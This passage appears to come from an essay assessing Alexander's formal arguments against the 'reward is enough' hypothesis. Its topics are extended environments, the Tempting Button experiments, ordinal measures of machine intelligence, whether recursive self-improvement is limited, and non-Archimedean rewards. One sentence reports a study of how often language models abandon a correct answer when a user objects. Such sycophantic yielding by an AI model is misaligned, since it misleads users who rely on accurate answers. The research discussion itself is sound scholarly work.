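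This makes it partly possible to reward an agent for typing its own code. An extended environment could run the typed program alongside a copy of the agent, with a time limit, and punish any difference in behaviour. It couldn't check every possible history. Under the formal definition, it also couldn't distinguish an agent from the version with the useless extra line, but two programs that always act the same way are equally good descriptions of the agent. Alexander and colleagues have implemented a more modest environment called SelfRecognition, which displays statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1" and rewards the agent for correctly judging whether they are true.

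They also propose a measure of self-reflection, Υ_ext, which is the Legg–Hutter measure with extended environments in place of ordinary ones. Unlike the original, it can give different scores to two agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment.

For example, suppose agent 1 always takes action a. Agent 2 does the same, except that it would take action b after one particular history in which it took b on the first turn. Agent 2 never takes b on the first turn, so that history never occurs, and the two agents behave identically in every ordinary environment. An extended environment can run each agent on the impossible history and give a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b. Agent 1 then receives a total reward of 1, and agent 2 receives 0.

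### The Tempting Button

In the Tempting Button environment, the agent faces a button on 25% of turns. On those turns, it gets +1 for pushing the button and −1 for not pushing it. On the other 75%, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment simulates what the agent would have done if there had been a button, and gives it −1 if it would have pushed the button and +1 if it wouldn't have.

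Always pushing therefore earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn on average, and never pushing earns +0.5. Yet whenever there is a button, pushing it brings an immediate reward and does no harm later. An agent that pushes with probability p, in reality and in simulation, averages 0.5 − p, so one can work backwards from a score to a rough rate of pushing. These are the results for four standard learning algorithms over 100,000 steps:

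| Agent | Average reward per turn | Implied rate of pushing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | nearly 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

Tossing a coin would have averaged 0, so all four did worse than chance. PPO may have scored better just because it was slower to learn to push, not because it understood more.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this for two of the agents, Q-learning and DQN. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied environments that respond to the agent's policy and not only to its actions. They proved that a value-based learner, which estimates how much reward each action brings and prefers the best, can converge to a policy only if it is *ratifiable*. Roughly, a policy is ratifiable if each action it chooses is the best one available, given that the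 agent follows that policy. Never pushing is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would still do better by pushing a button when faced with one. Q-learning and DQN are value-based, so they can't settle on never pushing, the best policy here, however long they train. A2C and PPO adjust their policies more directly, so the theorem doesn't obviously cover them.

An agent that ignores its observations and never pushes anything would get the top score without any self-reflection. Alexander and colleagues recognise that trivial agents can do well in simple environments by luck, and they claim only that a good *average* over many extended environments requires self-reflection.

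### The Reality Check

Alexander and colleagues also tried to improve standard agents by adding a step they call the Reality Check. Before acting, the modified agent checks that it would have taken each past action in its history. If so, it acts as usual. If not, the history can't be real, and from then on the agent repeats the action it would take on its first turn. The check never fails in real interactions, so in ordinary environments the modified agent behaves exactly like the original.

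The check matters in an environment such as Ignore Rewards, which gives a reward of +1 if the agent acts as it would have if every reward so far had been 0, and −1 otherwise. A normal learner's behaviour depends on its rewards, so the simulated history with zero rewards soon contains an action that the agent wouldn't have taken. From then on, the modified agent's simulated copy always takes the same action. The environment therefore rewards that action and punishes all others, which is easy to learn.

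For the experiment, Alexander and colleagues combined Ignore Rewards with CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. It is like giving a player two joysticks that work identically but differ in colour. The player has to balance the pole, and receives a penalty for using a different joystick from the one it would have used if all its rewards had been 0. A second combined environment rewarded agents for choosing joysticks as if their learning rate were half its true value. DQN and PPO each played 10,000 episodes of both environments, with and without the Reality Check, and the researchers repeated everything with ten random seeds. The check significantly improved both agents in both environments.

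Alexander and colleagues regard checking one's own past as inherently self-reflective, though they say that whether it raises Υ_ext depends on how the measure weights environments. But the researchers built the check in, so the agents didn't learn it. It also works by making the simulated copy predictable, which simplifies the environment but gives the agent no information about itself. The check would make no difference in the formal version of Tempting Button, because the simulated history differs from the real one only in the latest observation, so all the past actions pass.

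### Later tests

These results come from a 2022 code library and the standard agents of that time. Later work has mostly approached self-knowledge in other ways. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent that evaluates whole policies by their worst-case results. They used Newcomb's problem, in which the contents of a box depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. In their version, a transparent box holds $1, and a closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the closed box is best if the predictor is more than 55% accurate, and the agent consistently chose the best policy. However, it already had the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. An agent can evidently handle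 this kind of environment if someone supplies the rules, but in Tempting Button it has to discover them.

Language models can answer questions about what they would do, much as SelfRecognition requires. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared such answers with actual behaviour for 12 model configurations on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The largest models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

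Other evidence is more favourable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Models can also avoid introspection. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are usually bad at estimating what they would have decided in different circumstances, and lets them ask a copy of themselves instead. This gives the agent the power that an extended environment has, and it avoids the endless regress as long as the copy gets a different question and doesn't consult a further copy.

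Training a model to describe itself can also change what it is meant to describe. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour can improve its predictions of that behaviour, but also changes the behaviour, so the model partly describes how it used to behave. This problem does not arise in Alexander's framework, where an agent's code stays fixed while its history grows, so the target k does not change. A neural network rewarded for writing down its own weights would change those weights each time it learned from the reward.

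## What do Alexander's formal measures of intelligence add to the case?

Before replying to Silver and colleagues, Alexander had published two arguments that could cast doubt on their conjecture. In 2019, he argued that a machine may be unable to design a machine more intelligent than itself. In 2020, he argued that the real numbers are too limited to serve as rewards for an AGI. Both arguments start from the idea that the real numbers may not be enough to measure intelligence.

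### Measuring intelligence with ordinals

The ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the smallest infinite ordinal, and then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, introduces them through programs that print other programs:

- The program "End" stops without printing anything. It stands for 0.
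- A program that prints "End" and then stops stands for 1.
- A program that prints the program for 1 and then stops stands for 2.
- A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω.

These programs are called *notations*. Any program that prints only notations is itself a notation, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals those notations stand for. So a program that prints only the program for ω stands for ω + 1. Someone who has written programs for ω, ω·2 and ω·3 can spot the pattern and write one for ω², which is greater than all of them. But no program can print all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a notation, so it would have to print itself and stand for an ordinal greater than its own.

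Alexander conjectures that each leap beyond all earlier techniques takes more intelligence than the one before. He therefore defines the level of a knowing agent as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal whose program the agent knows to be a notation. An agent that recognises only the programs for 0, 1 and 2 has level 3. One that recognises only the programs above for all the finite numbers has level ω.

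### Why a trusted creation ranks below its designer

Suppose agent A knows the code of agent B and also knows that B is truthful. Alexander says that A *totally endorses* B, and he proves that A's level must then be higher than B's:

1. A knows B's code, so A can write a program P that prints exactly the programs B knows to be notations.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything P prints really is a notation.
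3. A knows that any program that prints only notations is itself a notation. So A knows that P is a notation.
4. A's level is therefore higher than the ordinal P stands for.
5. That ordinal is the smallest one greater than all those B recognises, which is B's level by definition.

A only needs to paste B's code into a larger program and reason about the result, so it never needs to run B.

It follows that no chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next can continue forever. The level would fall at every step, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals is always finite. For example, the first step down from ω must reach a finite number, such as 1,000, which leaves at most 1,000 more steps. Reinhardt's result is a special case of the theorem, since an agent that totally endorsed itself would have a higher level than its own.

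### Does the theorem rule out an intelligence explosion?

In an intelligence explosion, each machine designs a better one. Alexander argues that a machine that designs another presumably knows the new machine's code. If it wants the new machine to be intelligent, it will make sure that the machine doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods. The designer would then totally endorse the new machine and have a higher level than its creation. Alexander therefore considers an explosion "not a foregone conclusion" even if machines become very advanced.

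Alexander allows one exception to the theorem, in which two machines each write part of a third and keep their parts secret from each other, so that neither knows the whole code. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander 2020) compares this to a principle in biology that no line of organisms can continue forever through single parents alone. The theorem still applies if a machine designs at random. If it knows that its creation is one of ten programs, and that the creation is truthful whichever one it is, then it can endorse all ten and outranks them all. Collaboration may not help for long either. If one machine designed both collaborators, and could work out the code and truthfulness of their joint creation, it would outrank that creation too.

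The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the designer *knows* its creation is truthful. A designer can aim for truthfulness, and even achieve it, without knowing that it has. Alexander's own theorem shows how to design a more intelligent machine. Take a truthful parent that has a copy of its own code. It can write a child that knows everything the parent knows, plus the parent's code and the fact that the parent is truthful. These additions are true, so the child is truthful as well. The child totally endorses the parent, so the child has the higher level. It can write a still higher grandchild in the same way, and so on forever. But the parent can't know that its child is truthful, because then the theorem would put the parent's level above the child's. Alexander comes close to this point when he says that a machine can print a copy of itself but can't know that the copy is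 truthful.

The theorem therefore limits only what designers can certify. People already build machines that they can't certify. The developers of a neural network have all of its code and weights, but they can't prove that everything it asserts is true. They train it and test it. The agents on PostTrainBench likewise judged the models they trained by test scores. The lack of proof may be a serious worry for anyone who wants a guarantee about each new generation of machines, but it doesn't prevent people from building more capable ones.

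The measure also ranks only mathematical knowledge. Alexander concedes that a lower-ranked child might be faster, better at solving problems and more useful in practice, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures. But "Reward is enough" is in large part about speed and problem-solving.

A child can go on to learn things its designer never knew, which creates a further difficulty. Alexander answers that at any moment the child has made only finitely many observations, so one could tell the designer what they were. But doing so changes the designer, so the argument shows only that the updated designer outranks its child, not that the original one does.

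Alexander doubts in his 2021 reply that the environment M_f would lead to dramatic success "for reasons outside the scope of this paper". The theorem could plausibly be one of them, but he doesn't name it. He cites the Knight–Darwin paper only when he suggests that a job that takes several people may take several AGIs. If he did have the theorem in mind, it would only weakly support his doubt, because M_f requires a proof that the child always returns an action, which is much less than a proof that everything the child believes is true. A parent could satisfy M_f with a simple learning algorithm that knows nothing at first and later outperforms the parent.

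### The Archimedean trap

In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) argues that real-number rewards misrepresent some tasks because those tasks are like the ordinals. Ordinary (real) numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that if you keep adding the same positive amount, however small, you eventually pass any number. The ordinals lack this property, since adding 1 to 0 again and again never reaches ω.

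A collection of things, some of which are significantly less than others, is *non-Archimedean* if it contains an infinite sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, …, each significantly less than the next, and an item y that is not significantly less than any of them. A function f measures the collection accurately if there is a fixed r > 0 such that one item is significantly less than another exactly when its score is at least r lower. Alexander's Proposition 5 is that no real-valued function accurately measures a non-Archimedean collection. If f did, the scores of x₀, x₁, x₂, … would rise by at least r each time and eventually exceed the score of y by at least r. Then y would be significantly less than one of the x's, a contradiction.

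His most solid example uses mathematical theories. Let x₀ be Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Let x₁ be x₀ plus the statement that x₀ is consistent, let x₂ be x₁ plus the statement that x₁ is consistent, and so on. Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so each theory is stronger than the one before. Let y be Peano arithmetic plus the statement that all these theories taken together are consistent. Then y is stronger than each of them. Alexander imagines an agent that types theories, each with a proof of its consistency, and receives applause according to their strength. If the applause is measured in real numbers, it can't be accurate in his sense.

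The growth rates of functions show a similar pattern, since n, n², n³ and so on all eventually fall behind 2ⁿ. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) discuss a way to measure intelligence using growth rates. A predictor tries to guess each binary digit that an opponent will choose, and beats the opponent if it makes only finitely many mistakes. The measure depends on how fast running times grow for the opponents the predictor can beat. They argue that a good scale for growth rates probably needs something other than real numbers.

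If the quality of RL agents is also non-Archimedean, every real-valued f in M_f will be inaccurate. But "accurate" is a strong requirement here. Real numbers can still put the theories in the right order, with rewards of 0 for x₀, 1/2 for x₁, 3/4 for x₂ and so on, and 1 for y. The stronger theory always earns more, so an agent would choose correctly between any two. However, the increases in reward soon become tiny, and a real learner might not notice them. Also, nobody can type infinitely many theories, and for any finite list ranked from weakest to strongest, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on are accurate.

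### Two buttons

The sizes of rewards matter more when an agent has to choose between them. In Alexander's example, a red button always gives a reward of +1. A blue button gives an infinite reward on every press whose number is a power of 2 (the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on) and nothing on other presses. The waits between infinite rewards keep doubling, but an infinite reward is worth any finite wait, so the agent should keep pressing blue.

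Suppose we replace the infinite reward with 1,000,000. An agent that has just received a blue reward then faces these choices:

| Last rewarded blue press | Presses until the next reward | Average blue reward per press |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 262,144 (2¹⁸) | 262,144 | 3.81 |
| 524,288 (2¹⁹) | 524,288 | 1.91 |
| 1,048,576 (2²⁰) | 1,048,576 | 0.95 |

After press 2²⁰, the red button is permanently more rewarding, so the finite reward leads the agent to give up on the blue button. We could prevent this by making the blue reward grow with the wait, but Alexander objects that this just builds the right answer into the reward, which would not be feasible in environments too complicated for us to understand.

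A simpler fix works if the agent has a limited lifetime. If it will press at most a trillion times, a fixed blue reward of two trillion is enough, because one more blue reward is worth more than any possible number of red ones. The example is a problem only for an agent that acts forever, or for a designer who can't put any limit on how long it will act.

Alexander suggests two remedies. One is *preference-based* learning, which tells the agent which of two behaviours is better instead of giving it a number. The other is to take rewards from a richer number system. He considers three:

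- Formal Laurent series, which add layers of infinite and infinitely small numbers, are fairly practical, but the strength of mathematical theories is too rich even for them.
- The hyperreal numbers are rich enough, but they depend on a mathematical object that provably exists and that nobody can explicitly construct.
- The surreal numbers, which contain both of the other systems, seem to him the most promising, though he hesitates to call them practical.

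By 2021, he apparently did not want his case to depend on this argument. His reply lists rewards from other number systems among the harmless variations in the definition of RL.

### Could ordinary rewards still be enough?

Alexander argues that traditional RL "will probably not yield AGI", as his subtitle puts it, because an AGI should at least be able to attempt non-Archimedean tasks. But Silver and colleagues can reply that an agent may learn to attempt a task without ever receiving rewards for it. Their pebble collector might take up mathematics to improve its quarrying machines, and could then try to write strong theories if somebody asked. Human mathematicians try to write such theories without ever having received infinite rewards. Proposition 5 limits which tasks we can specify accurately with real-number rewards, but it doesn't limit the abilities an agent can acquire from those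 rewards.

Real-number rewards may still be unable to express some goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which ones, given how they formalised the question. They studied Sutton's older claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward, which they treat as distinct from the reward-is-enough hypothesis. They represented a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and proved that a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can express such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

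Infinite rewards violate the fourth axiom, *continuity*. Suppose you prefer A to B and B to C. Continuity requires that, for some probability p, you are indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Alexander mentions cancer treatment, where one might want to count a patient's death as infinitely bad. Let A be a cure, B a cure with a mild headache, and C death. If death is infinitely bad, the gamble is worse than B when it carries any chance of death, and better than B when it carries none, since it is then a certain cure. So no value of p makes the gamble and B equally good.

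Some non-Archimedean orderings satisfy continuity, such as the one given by rewards of 0, 1/2, 3/4 and so on for the theories and 1 for y. Continuity rules out also requiring each step to add at least some fixed positive amount while y stays above every theory. So the question is whether an AGI needs goals that meet this requirement. People say that a life is priceless, but they accept small risks of death to save a few minutes on the road, so their actual preferences seem closer to continuity. Alexander's case is stronger for rules that a designer wants an agent to follow whatever reward it gives up.

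*Scalar reward is not enough* criticises single-number rewards on different grounds. It argues that intelligent agents have to balance several objectives, such as speed, energy use and safety in a self-driving car, and should receive a separate reward for each. It overlaps somewhat with Alexander's argument, because one of its examples is a *lexicographic* ordering, which uses a second objective only to break ties on the first. A strict rule of "safety first, then speed" gives safety infinite weight relative to speed, and so violates continuity.

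But most of its case doesn't depend on infinity. A weighted sum of objectives can miss some of the best compromises between them. An agent that sees each objective separately can also adapt quickly when priorities change, and it can explain what it traded away. The paper accepts that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal objectives, as animals did through evolution, but considers it more practical to design them in. That is a good engineering argument, but it doesn't refute the by-product reply. The paper's remedy would not fully satisfy Alexander either, because a fixed number of rewards in strict order of priority is less rich than the Laurent series, which he already finds insufficient for mathematical theories.

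### Agents that tie

In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen later described a related problem in the Legg–Hutter measure. Their example is a "Garden of Eden" environment with one forbidden action. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the start and loses it the first time it takes that action. One agent takes the forbidden action with probability 1% on each turn, and another with probability 99%. After n turns, their expected totals are 0.99ⁿ and 0.01ⁿ. The first agent is clearly better, but both totals approach 0 as n grows, so the two agents tie over an infinite lifetime.

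Alexander and Pedersen turn this into a tie in measured intelligence by constructing a suitable programming language for writing the environments, since the measure's weights depend on that language. Every environment has a mirror image in which all rewards change sign. These two agents ignore their rewards, so each agent's total in an environment is the negative of its total in the mirror image. In the constructed language, every environment except the garden and its mirror image has a shortest program as long as its mirror image's, so the two totals cancel out. The garden's shortest program is 1 bit long and its mirror image's is 2 bits long. Each agent's measured intelligence is therefore (1/2 − 1/4) times its total in the garden, which is 0 for both agents.

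Their solution is a version of the measure that takes hyperreal values. It uses the whole sequence of scores instead of only the limit, so the better agent gets a higher score, though still an infinitely small one. They accept that their programming language is contrived, but conjecture that similar ties occur with more familiar languages. They also note that giving less weight to later rewards would break the tie, though Legg and Hutter had reasons for not doing so.

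If M_f used the original real-valued measure with their contrived language, a parent would earn the same reward for either agent. But the agents tie only in the infinite limit. An f that ran each child in the garden for 100 turns would use only ordinary numbers and still give the better agent about 0.37 on average and the other almost nothing.
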